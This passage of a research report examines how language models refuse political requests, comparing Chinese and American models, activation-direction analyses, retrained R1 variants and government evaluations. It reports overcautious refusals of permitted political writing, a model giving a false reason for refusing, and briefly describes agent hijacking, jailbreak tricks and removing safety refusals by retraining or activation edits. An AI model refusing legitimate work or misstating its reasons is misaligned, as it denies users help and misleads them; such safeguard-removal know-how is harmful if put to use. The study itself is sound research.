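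The average also covers large differences between companies. Organising raised refusals by 49 points for Doubao, 42 for Qwen and 19 for Kimi, but made almost no difference for DeepSeek. DeepSeek reacted strongly to the mention of China, but its refusals did not follow the distinction that King and colleagues found on social media.

The refusals look more like caution about political organising in general than protection of the Chinese government. If the models were meant to protect that government from protest, the gap between refusal rates for organising and writing requests should be larger for China than elsewhere. The published figures show that it was not much larger. The models refused 86% of all requests about China, so even if they refused every organising request, they must have refused at least 72% of the writing requests. The gap for China can therefore be at most 28 percentage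 points, while the gap elsewhere must average about 27 or more. Doubao refused almost everything about China, so nearly all of its gap comes from requests about foreign and invented places.

King and colleagues found that censors left much criticism alone, though later studies questioned this. The clearest departure from that finding is the 42% refusal rate for criticism that does not organise people. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models enforce a recognisable political boundary but apply it too broadly. This fits their explanation of why companies block too much.

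The wording of the requests may have inflated that figure. Some writing requests asked for help with an "evidence-based strike brief" or a "boycott brief", even though the user planned to work alone. A filter for words such as "strike" could have blocked these requests without detecting any criticism.

### Did the models recognise what they refused?

A model might refuse harmless criticism because it cannot tell criticism from a call to protest. Liu and colleagues tested this by giving the Chinese models the same requests, in Chinese, and asking them only to classify each one. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled 95% of the political writing requests as not involving organising. They also labelled nearly all the organising requests correctly.

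The models still refused some requests that they had themselves classified as not organising anyone. DeepSeek refused 35% of these, Qwen 18% and Kimi 8%. The figures are provisional because they combine classifications made in Chinese with refusals made in English, but they show that an inability to draw the distinction is unlikely to explain most of the excess refusals. What triggered those refusals is still unclear, because a model may be able to classify a request when asked but not use that ability when deciding whether to help.

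Doubao declined to classify the requests 62 of 432 times, and 61 of those refusals involved organising people in China around a political issue. It did classify requests about organising a tree-planting day in China. The classification task did not involve helping with a protest, so caution about helping protesters cannot easily explain the refusals.

Refusing often did not make a model's restrictions robust, since rewording a request frequently got the help that a model had first withheld.

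### The same test in Chinese

When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, organising still raised refusals by about 29 points, but the difference between China and foreign countries shrank from 62 points to roughly 20. The models also deflected more often, in 23% of political answers in Chinese compared with 2% in English. They sent users to official channels or qualified their advice so heavily that they gave only part of the help requested.

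The main results count a reply as a refusal only if it gives no real help, so they miss these partial answers. When the researchers counted them as failures to help, the difference between China and foreign countries in the Chinese-language test widened to 32 points. That is still about half the English figure, and the study does not explain the rest of the drop from English to Chinese. The Chinese results also come from AI classifications, and nobody had yet resolved the disagreements between them.

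Frank found an even sharper change in Zhipu's GLM-Z1. It answered all 32 English questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party accurately and in detail. When asked in Chinese, it refused questions about Tiananmen Square, censorship and Hong Kong. Lack of information cannot explain those refusals, and testing only in English would have missed them.

### Could the models be protecting the user?

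Changing only the place named in a request also changes the facts. Independent strikes and protests are more dangerous in Guangzhou than in Lyon, even if the user calls them lawful. A model could refuse because participants might be arrested, which would be a safety refusal. American models refused 23% of the requests about China and none about foreign democracies, perhaps partly because of that danger.

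This explanation is plausible for protests and even for published criticism, but it doesn't explain refusals to support the government, since a person who writes an article in favour of the government's pension plan runs little risk of arrest. The requests about China were split equally among organising for the government, organising against it, writing for it and writing against it. Even if the Chinese models refused everything in the other three groups, they must have refused at least 44% of the requests to write in support of a government policy to reach their overall refusal rate of 86%.

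A clearer test would include activities that are politically sensitive in China but safe for the user. Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) came closer in *InfoOps Bench*, where they asked models to write social media posts in English. They compared 50 uncontroversial political statements, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics, with 50 factual statements critical of China, including one about the killings in Tiananmen Square. Each statement came with four differently worded instructions, and none of the requests involved organising a protest.

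DeepSeek V4 Flash produced the requested message for 96% of the uncontroversial prompts but only 18% of those critical of China. Kimi K3's rate fell from 88% to 24%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 96% to 41%. No non-Chinese model's rate fell by more than 18 points, and Claude Opus 5 wrote the critical posts more often than the uncontroversial ones. But the two sets of prompts contained different statements, so this comparison is less exact than one that changes only the place. Testing equally harsh statements about other governments would have shown how much of the drop came from criticism itself.

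The same study illustrates how political filtering can improve a safety score. It mainly measured whether models help spread claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked media. Kimi K3 did so for only 25% of prompts, which made it look much safer than most of the models. Quelle and colleagues conclude that censorship partly explains DeepSeek's and Kimi's low compliance. That conclusion follows only if many of the claims concerned subjects those companies filter, which the comparison with criticism of China cannot establish.

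### Is the subject forbidden, or only the phrasing?

Frank suggests a clue that doesn't depend on comparing countries. A model that refuses a subject however the user phrases the question probably has a restriction on it, while a model that refuses only provocative phrasings may just be cautious about inflammatory language.

To test this, Frank wrote questions on eight subjects at four levels: neutral, pointed, accusatory and provocative. Frank reports that Chinese models refused even neutral questions such as "What happened at Tiananmen Square?" Microsoft's Phi-4-mini refused only the stronger phrasings, such as one that called Xi Jinping an authoritarian dictator.

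The idea is useful, but there is little evidence for this contrast. In Frank's tables, Phi-4-mini refused no questions in English. It refused questions in Chinese, but all the Chinese questions were accusatory or provocative, so the test cannot show whether it would have refused a neutral one. The Chinese models in the same table rarely refused in English either. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at four of 32 questions (12.5%).

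Even a well-designed version of this test would leave some cases unclear. A company might ban a whole subject to avoid controversy, with no government involved. A state might also allow neutral questions about an event and forbid only accusations, which would make its censorship look like ordinary caution.

### Removing the political content

Yadav and colleagues tried to separate censorship from safety by removing the explicit political request from their 3,600 prompts. They built half the prompts from tweets that Twitter had removed or withheld in Germany, France, India, Turkey and Russia. The other half came from a collection of prompts sensitive in China, which a DeepSeek model rewrote for six countries.

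They then used GPT-4o to extract the topics from each prompt and insert them into a standard question: "Can you answer questions about [topics]?" For example, a request for a leaflet condemning the police in Hong Kong might become a question about whether the model can discuss Hong Kong, protests and policing. The researchers counted any complete refusal of the new question as censorship, because the question no longer contained a harmful request.

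| Model | Refused the original prompts | Refused the topic questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 26.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek's retrained Llama | 25.8% | 11.8% |
| OLMo 7B | 21.0% | 2.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.5% | 7.0% |

By this measure, every model censored something, and Llama 3.1 8B and the DeepSeek model censored the most. But Llama's figure of 26.7% is unreliable because it is based on only 13% of the model's replies to the topic questions. The researchers classified the rest as irrelevant or nonsensical and left them out.

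The drop in refusals is also hard to interpret. Replacing a request with a list of topics removes both the political demand and anything harmful, so either removal could explain the drop. Yadav and colleagues say at one point that a drop in refusals suggests censorship, but then measure censorship by the refusals that remain. These standards are incompatible, because Llama 3.3 70B had the largest proportional drop and the fewest remaining refusals, so it would show the most censorship by the first standard and the least by the second.

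In another experiment, the researchers kept the prompts the same and altered two small models' internal processing, mathematically erasing the information that distinguished political prompts from harmful but non-political ones. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate fell from 63% to 15%, and OLMo's from 21% to 9%. This suggests that the prompts' political content caused many of Llama's refusals. But the same method made LlamaGuard 3, a model that checks text for safety, stop working altogether, so it may have damaged more than the models' ability to recognize politics.

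The study's results by country are less clear than those of the changed-place test. The models refused prompts about China and Russia most often and prompts about the United States and France least often. Yet the paper concludes that refusals do not differ across countries, apparently because each model was similarly strict or lenient about every country.

### Cause and stage of development

None of these tests can show that Chinese law caused a refusal. Changing the place named in a prompt shows that mentioning China matters, but neither this test nor Pan and Xu's comparison of companies can isolate the effect of the law. Liu and colleagues think the excess refusals could result from precaution under vague rules, safety training that spreads to nearby subjects, or text shaped by state media, but their data cannot separate these explanations.

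The law also doesn't produce the same behaviour in every Chinese model. In the test by Quelle and colleagues, GLM 5.2 wrote 92% of the posts critical of China, only 7 percentage points below its rate for uncontroversial posts, although its developer, Zhipu, is subject to the same national rules as DeepSeek and Moonshot. Companies may interpret those rules differently, or apply them differently to models they offer abroad.

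The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, warns in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) that a model's own explanation also will not establish whether a refusal comes from political filtering or general caution.

The tests also show little about where a restriction arose. Liu and colleagues counted blocks by a company's service filter as refusals, so their 86% may combine filtering with what the models learned in training. They note that the gap between China and foreign countries also appeared in the two open-weight models, at 37% and 22%. This suggests that the companies' service filters don't fully explain the gap, but one of the two models is American.

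Error messages can sometimes separate political filtering from general caution. In the test by Quelle and colleagues, Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of the 200 prompts critical of China before Kimi K3 could answer. Those 55 were roughly a third of the critical prompts for which Kimi did not produce the requested message. The other unsuccessful prompts reached the model, but the results don't show whether it learned to withhold those messages from its original training text or in post-training.

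## Can political filtering be removed without weakening safeguards?

Microsoft removed political filtering from DeepSeek's R1 without weakening its safeguards. According to Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, the retrained model of the same name answered almost all of Microsoft's test questions on blocked topics and complied with fewer than half as many harmful requests as the original. But Microsoft had added safety training at the same time. The American search company Perplexity also retrained R1 to remove its political censorship. Its version complied with slightly more harmful requests than the original, though the increase could easily be due to chance.

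### Do the two overlap inside a model?

If a model handled political topics and dangerous ones the same way internally, removing its political refusals would probably damage its safety refusals too. Frank checked five open-weight models for this overlap by comparing "directions" in their internal activity.

A model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents the text as a list of numbers (4,096 in Qwen3-8B). Frank averaged these lists over 24 prompts about subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, and again over 24 similar prompts about other subjects. The difference between the two averages, called the political direction, describes how the model's activity shifts when a question is politically sensitive. The safety direction is the same kind of difference, but between harmful and harmless prompts.

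The cosine measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists, adding up the results and dividing by the product of the two directions' lengths gives the cosine.

Suppose a model's activity consisted of only two numbers, and political questions shifted them by (2, 0) while harmful requests shifted them by (0, 3). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 0, so the cosine is 0 and the angle between the two directions is 90 degrees. If harmful requests shifted them by (2, 0.8) instead, the sum would be 4. Dividing 4 by the product of the two lengths, 2 and about 2.15, gives a cosine of 0.93, or an angle of about 22 degrees. The directions would then be nearly the same, so changing the model's activity along one would also change it along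 the other. A cosine of 0.06 is an angle of about 87 degrees, so the directions are almost unrelated.

The table shows the cosines Frank found between the political and safety directions, from early layers to late ones.

| Model | Developer | Layers 4–6 | Layers 8–12 | Layers 15–18 | Layers 20–24 | Layers 26–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alibaba | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
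| DeepSeek's small R1 model | DeepSeek | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Phi-4-mini | Microsoft | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 01.AI | −0.14 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GLM-4-9B | Zhipu | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.19 | −0.07 |

In four of the models, the two directions were close to unrelated at every layer. In GLM, they were nearly the same in the early layers and diverged in later ones. But this result depended on the prompts. When Frank used a broader set, the early-layer cosine similarity fell from 0.93 to 0.16, and the margin of error included zero. Frank suggests that GLM may reuse its safety detection for some narrow political topics. The overlap might also come from something incidental, such as similar wording in the narrow political prompts and the harmful ones.

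Frank's first estimate was badly wrong. It used only eight pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to find the safety direction, while the later estimate used 120.

| Model | Cosine with 8 pairs | Cosine with 120 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, middle layers | 0.14 to 0.45 | No higher than 0.06 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| GLM-4-9B, early layers | −0.11 | 0.93 |

With the small set, two models appeared to have an overlap when they had almost none, and the overlap in GLM did not show up. Frank now recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for the safety direction. The political direction still comes from only 24 pairs, which seems to be enough for Qwen3-8B, where resampling the prompts gave almost the same direction each time. GLM's political direction was much less stable.

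Even an accurate cosine is limited evidence. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions almost always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero, so a low value is expected unless the two are related. Finding a political direction also doesn't prove that a model censors anything. Yi has one but refused none of Frank's political questions in English and only about 6% in Chinese. Its low cosine is therefore weak evidence of how censorship and safety interact in a model that has both.

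A model can also link political censorship to safety refusals in ways that comparing one pair of directions doesn't show. Frank reports that suppressing the safety direction in Qwen3-8B removed its political censorship, although the cosine similarity between the safety and political directions was only about 0.05. In the detailed results, however, 35% of the replies were still refusals and another 23% were evasive. Those figures combine weak and strong interventions, which may explain the discrepancy.

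Suppressing the political direction gave factual answers in GLM, Phi and the small DeepSeek model, three of the four models Frank tried. The improvement was modest because many of their answers were already accurate. Human reviewers rated 15 of 32 answers fully accurate before the change and 17 of 32 after it. After the change, the fourth model, Qwen3-8B, described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor in place of Tiananmen, in 39% of its replies, and only 1% of its replies were accurate. Frank attributes this to Qwen3-8B storing facts about these events together with the signal that they are sensitive, so that suppressing the signal also damages the facts.

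Frank concludes that editing the political direction leaves safety behaviour intact in models where the political and safety directions are unrelated. But the results behind this conclusion only count accurate, evasive and invented answers to political questions. Testing whether the safeguards survived would require giving the edited models harmful requests.

### What happened when companies retrained R1

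Microsoft ran that kind of test on two retrained versions of R1, its own and Perplexity's.

Perplexity says it made R1 1776, a version of the R1 model, to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship. According to eWeek, a technology news site, experts identified about 300 topics that R1 might censor, and Perplexity collected prompts on them and retrained the model to answer more openly. When asked how Taiwan's independence might affect the share price of the chip company Nvidia, the original R1 avoided a forecast and repeated China's claim to Taiwan. R1 1776 gave a financial analysis that included possible Chinese retaliation against American companies.

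Perplexity then tested R1 1776 on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, using people and AI models to judge how often it evaded a question or gave a sanitised answer. It also found the model's mathematics and reasoning about as good as before. In its description, Perplexity reports no test on harmful requests.

Microsoft trained its version on about 350,000 examples in many languages, covering subjects on which people had reported bias in R1. It added 110,000 safety examples from a public dataset. It then tested the model with 3,300 prompts in 11 languages on topics that R1 blocked, and with 320 prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. It gave the same tests to the original R1 and to R1 1776.

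| Measure | R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts on blocked topics that the model answered | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Relevance of those answers (0 to 4) | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |
| Harmful requests that succeeded, judged by the answer | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |
| Harmful requests that succeeded, judged by the written reasoning | 39.4% | 32.5% | 13.4% |

R1 1776 is the closer test of what happens when a company removes only political filtering. It complied with 154 of the 320 harmful requests, compared with 141 for R1. A difference of 13 could easily be chance. Misinformation requests account for eight of the 13, since R1 complied with 27 of the 54 and R1 1776 with 35. Perhaps training a model to discuss disputed political claims openly also makes it more likely to write false ones, but eight requests are too few to establish that.

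R1 1776's reasoning appears safer than R1's, but the comparison is unreliable because Microsoft's scoring failed on 67 of R1 1776's reasoning texts and only 26 of R1's.

Microsoft's model, MAI-DS-R1, complied with 67 requests, 74 fewer than R1. More than half of that improvement came from requests to reproduce copyrighted text, which is a legal problem for a company but not what most people mean by danger. Without the copyright requests, R1 complied with about 34%, R1 1776 with 38% and MAI-DS-R1 with 19%, so Microsoft's model was still considerably safer than the other two. It did little better than R1 on cybercrime, complying with 20 of 52 requests compared with R1's 27.

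These results show that a company can remove most of a model's political refusals and strengthen its safeguards in the same round of training. They don't show how the political retraining alone affected the safeguards, because the 110,000 safety examples may have hidden some damage. R1's safeguards were also weak to begin with, since it already complied with 44% of the harmful requests. The same retraining might do more damage to a model with strong safeguards.

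Microsoft was also testing its own product against a competitor's. The political scores measure whether a model answered and how relevant the answer was, not whether it was true. A relevant answer about a massacre could score well even if it gave the wrong death toll.

Not all safeguards have to be in the model. When customers run MAI-DS-R1 on Microsoft's cloud service, a separate filter checks their prompts and the model's answers for harmful content by default. A business could use such a filter to block bomb-making instructions while the model answers questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. But someone who downloads the model can run it without the filter, and can also retrain it to drop its safety refusals, much as Perplexity retrained R1 to drop its political ones.

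### Does strict political filtering go with strong safeguards?

The evidence is mixed on whether companies that enforce political restrictions well also enforce safety restrictions well, even though China tests for both in the same assessment. R1 blocked many political subjects but complied with nearly half of the harmful requests, whereas the four Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested refused every non-political harmful request.

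The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tested several Chinese models. Its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek scored political narratives and security separately. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as American models. DeepSeek's most secure model was also 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert it from the user's task.

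That security test concerns "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads while working for a user, such as an email. A model could be easy to hijack and still refuse to help a user build a bomb. So the evaluation shows heavy political steering alongside weak security, but provides less evidence about refusals of dangerous requests.

CAISI's later evaluations mostly measured one or the other, or neither.

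| Model | Evaluation published | Political narratives | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Scored | Not scored |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Not scored | Not scored |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Not scored | Scored |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Not scored | Observed during hacking tests |

CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. The Chinese-language figure was similar to that of a 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI had added questions since the DeepSeek report, so the scores in the two reports are not comparable. CAISI (2026) measured only capability and cost for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

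CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) contains the most detailed test of safeguards on a model from Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used published tricks for getting around refusals. But it never refused any of ten tasks to develop working attacks on software without a stated malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, though much more often than the American ones. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it.

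GLM-5.2 also has relatively little political filtering, at least in English. It wrote nearly all the posts critical of China that Quelle and colleagues requested, although other tests of GLM models have had mixed results. Kimi K3 wrote far fewer of those posts, yet its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting cyberattacks on simulated targets in a joint test by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

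In this group, the models with stricter political filtering did not have stronger safeguards. If anything, the frankest model had some of the better safeguards. But this compares only a few models across different tests, and GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were equally willing to develop software attacks. A company's safeguards probably depend more on what it chooses to train for than on how much political content it filters.

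The comparison with American models is also uneven. CAISI ran downloaded copies of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models on its own servers, but tested the American models with their companies' service filters switched on. This setup is realistic, because an attacker can download the Chinese models but has to use the American ones through a filtered service. However, some of the gap may come from the missing filters rather than weaker training. CAISI acknowledges that the results might differ on the Chinese companies' own services. DeepSeek's service, for example, has a filter that reduces unsafe answers.

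### The evaluator's interest

CAISI is not a neutral party. NIST's announcement of the DeepSeek evaluation quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that American AI "dominates". The center has since changed its name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says its duties include assessing "adversary" systems for "malign foreign influence", protecting American technology from burdensome foreign regulation, and ensuring US dominance of international standards.

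This interest probably affects CAISI's choice of what to measure more than the results it reports. Its political score counts agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, so it can't detect a model that repeats Washington's. CAISI keeps its safeguard benchmarks private, which prevents developers from training on the questions but also prevents outsiders from checking them. However, it has published results that favour Chinese models. It found GLM-5.2 harder to hijack than other open-weight models, Kimi K2 Thinking relatively uncensored in English, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

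The center's latest assessment of a Chinese model, published on 17 September 2026, covers the cyber capabilities of GLM-5.3, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.3.

Chinese companies' own results could provide a check on American evaluations, but few are public. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results available by launch. The companies may have tested many of the others privately, and they have to submit an assessment to the regulator for chatbots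 offered to the public in China, so more results may exist that outside researchers cannot read.

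## Does the same confusion arise outside China?

American chatbots also cite safety, the law or company policy when they refuse political requests, and the reason is sometimes false. In a March 2026 test by the Oversight Board, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a protest flyer against Turkey's president, saying that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". Yet it wrote every flyer the researchers requested against Donald Trump and King Charles III.

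State control can affect people outside China through text that governments have shaped, through Chinese models inside other companies' products, and through pressure from other governments. But many refusals that look like censorship probably have a different cause.

### State media in the training text

A government can influence a model without contacting its developer, because developers train on text from the open web. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this influence for China in six linked studies.

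The researchers took about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from China's central government, and another 200,000 from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas, and searched for long matching passages in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64%, roughly 41 times the number that come from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still keep most of the matching documents.

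Commercial developers don't publish their training text, so the researchers looked for signs of it in the models' output. They gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of distinctive phrases from Chinese state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web.

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by further training Meta's Llama 2 13B, whose original training data contained little Chinese, on Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, almost 80% of the model's answers in Chinese about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news and ordinary web text had weaker effects. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while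 a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

The commercial models showed a similar slant. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, but chose it only about half the time when the question was not about China. With an AI model as the judge, the figure was 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. The Associated Press gives an example in *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (ABC News, 2026). Asked whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered in English that it is not generally considered one, but in Chinese that this depends on the definition.

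The pattern extends beyond China. The researchers chose 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of a language's speakers, and asked about each country in that language and in English. Asking in a country's own language tended to produce answers more favourable to its government when the country had less press freedom.

This last result is a correlation, and people writing in their own language may praise their country without the state telling them to. The Llama experiment partly addresses that objection, since scripted articles had a stronger effect than other Chinese text. But nobody outside the companies knows how closely the experiment resembles the training of commercial models. Waight and colleagues believe that governments have so far influenced models unintentionally, by controlling their own media.

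### Blander answers, but not more refusals

Text shaped by the state seems to change the tone of answers more than it causes refusals. Ahmed and colleagues tested this by giving seven American models the same Chinese sentences in Simplified characters, which mainland China uses, and in Traditional characters. Between November 2024 and January 2025, they asked each model to "tell me about" 491 ordinary nouns and 1,147 sensitive subjects, including 500 people detained for exercising their rights. They repeated each request ten times.

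ChatGPT's answers about the Uyghurs differed between Simplified and Traditional Chinese. In Simplified Chinese, it described the group's festivals, music and crafts, and mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority, while in Traditional Chinese it described camps, surveillance and genocide.

Five of the seven models refused more often in Traditional Chinese than in Simplified, the opposite of what we would expect if censored text made models refuse. The models gave 9,835 refusals in Traditional Chinese and 7,850 in Simplified, and most of the difference came from one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. Sexual subjects led to more refusals than any other category, which suggests that many of the refusals were ordinary safety filtering. The higher count in Traditional Chinese does not fit the earlier finding, cited by Noels and colleagues, that Western models avoid banned subjects only in Simplified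 Chinese.

The evidence for blander answers is stronger but still mixed. Four models gave significantly more neutral answers about sensitive subjects in Simplified Chinese. Two of them, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, also differed between scripts on the ordinary nouns, which censorship should not affect. Ahmed and colleagues trained a program to recognise text resembling censored Chinese writing. It flagged many of the Claude models' answers in Traditional Chinese and almost none in Simplified, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

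### Chinese models inside other companies' products

American companies such as Airbnb and Uber use Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, according to CBS News. Suppose a travel company builds an assistant on Qwen, and a customer planning a trip to Hong Kong gets an evasive answer about the 2019 protests. The customer sees only the travel company's name and could easily mistake the evasion for company policy.

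A product like this escapes the filters on the Chinese developer's own service but keeps whatever restrictions the model learned in training.

The Oversight Board tested this kind of arrangement by running DeepSeek's R1 and V3.2 on Google's cloud, mostly on servers in the United States. The setup did not include DeepSeek's filter, and the researchers switched off Google's optional filters. They asked the models whether China's leaders and institutions had done a good job, deserved support, or gave people good reasons to protest. All 60 of V3.2's answers sided with the authorities, as did 84% of R1's 56 answers, compared with 2% of the 60 answers from xAI's Grok 4 Fast.

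Only 2% of R1's answers about Turkey favoured the authorities. But both DeepSeek models favoured the authorities in more than 60% of their answers about Cambodia, so Chinese censorship rules may not explain the whole pattern.

Restrictions can spread further if a company trains its own model on a Chinese model's answers, as Aleph Alpha suspects Nvidia did. Such a model can look almost uncensored in English, as Naseh and colleagues found, and still repeat propaganda in Chinese. A company that tests it only in English could miss a problem that its Chinese-speaking customers would notice immediately.

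### Duties to block and conditions of purchase

Some governments outside China have acted against chatbots directly. In July 2025 a Turkish court ordered a block on some of Grok's posts after the chatbot insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The order created a legal duty to block the posts, and it fits Pan and Xu's definition of censorship.

The order restricted particular posts in Turkey, and xAI does not appear to have made its models less critical of Turkey's government worldwide. Eight months later, Grok 4 Fast refused none of the Oversight Board's requests for flyers and limericks criticising the authorities, in Turkey or elsewhere. None of its 60 opinions about Turkey's leaders and institutions was favourable. But the researchers accessed the model through Microsoft's cloud from an Australian address, so the results don't show what Grok's users in Turkey receive.

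The US government has instead set conditions on the AI models it buys. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It bars federal agencies from buying models that incorporate "ideological biases or social agendas", including "diversity, equity, and inclusion", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client alert *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). The models they buy must be "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality".

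The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into instructions that December. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to include the unbiased AI principles in new contracts for language models. Government Executive (2025) reports that agencies should also modify existing contracts. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) shows that agencies have begun to apply the memo.

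An AI company that rejects these terms loses federal business but can keep selling the same model to everyone else, so the order isn't state-mandated censorship under Pan and Xu's definition. It could still affect the public if a company trains one model for all its customers and adjusts it to keep a government contract. A company could limit this effect by keeping a separate version for federal agencies. The terms are also vague, much like China's ban on harming the nation's image, and a company that misinterprets them could lose its contract.

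A newer American proposal goes beyond government purchases. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, sought comments on a policy statement about AI companies that secretly train models to answer factual questions with "ideologically motivated distortions". *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) calls the premise speculative and contrasts it with the refusals that the Oversight Board measured the same month.

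### Refusals to criticise restrictive governments

The Oversight Board asked ten models to criticise authorities in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively punish such criticism, while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States do not. The Board chose four targets in each place, such as the leader by name and the government in general. It requested a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about each target, making each request five times in English from Australia.

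On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of requests about the other countries. The table shows eight of the ten models.

| Model | Developer | Refused about permissive places | Refused about restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 4% | 30% |
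| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0% | 0% |

The models were more cautious about restrictive countries only in some respects. They declined to give a political opinion 41% of the time for both groups of countries, and they refused more than 90% of requests to justify or joke about violence, wherever the target was.

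The chatbots' explanations for refusing mixed law with safety. Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer against Thailand's king, citing "lèse-majesté laws", which punish insults to the monarchy, although the request came from Australia. DeepSeek V3.2 gave both Saudi law and the risk to protesters as reasons for one refusal. Llama often replied only "I can't help with that", which would also fit a request for bomb-making instructions.

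The study links restrictive laws to refusals but doesn't show that the laws cause them, because the ten places differ in many other ways. The researchers estimate that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times higher for restrictive countries, but with so few places the estimate is very uncertain, with a margin of error from 2.8 to 27. Taiwan doesn't fit the pattern. Criticising its leaders is legal, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, higher than at least one restrictive country. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 48% of the requests about Taiwan and 8% of those about the other permissive places.

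An earlier and much larger study also found political refusals in American models. Noels and colleagues asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures in the six official UN languages. Only 3.3% of the 156,486 replies they analysed were refusals. Among Western models, Gemini 1.5 Pro with its default safety settings refused most often, especially about people from the United States and other developed countries. Many of these refusals were error messages from its safety filter. A safety filter can therefore withhold a politician's biography without any government requesting it.

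The researchers also looked for facts that one model left out but at least 80% of the models included, such as an accusation that a politician had committed a crime. Anthropic's Claude was among the models that omitted such facts most often, but it also wrote shorter answers, which may explain some of the omissions.

### Why do American models refuse?

The American models that Liu and colleagues tested refused 22.9% of political requests about China, none of those about foreign democracies, and 0.3% of those about invented places. Nearly all the refused requests involved organising other people.

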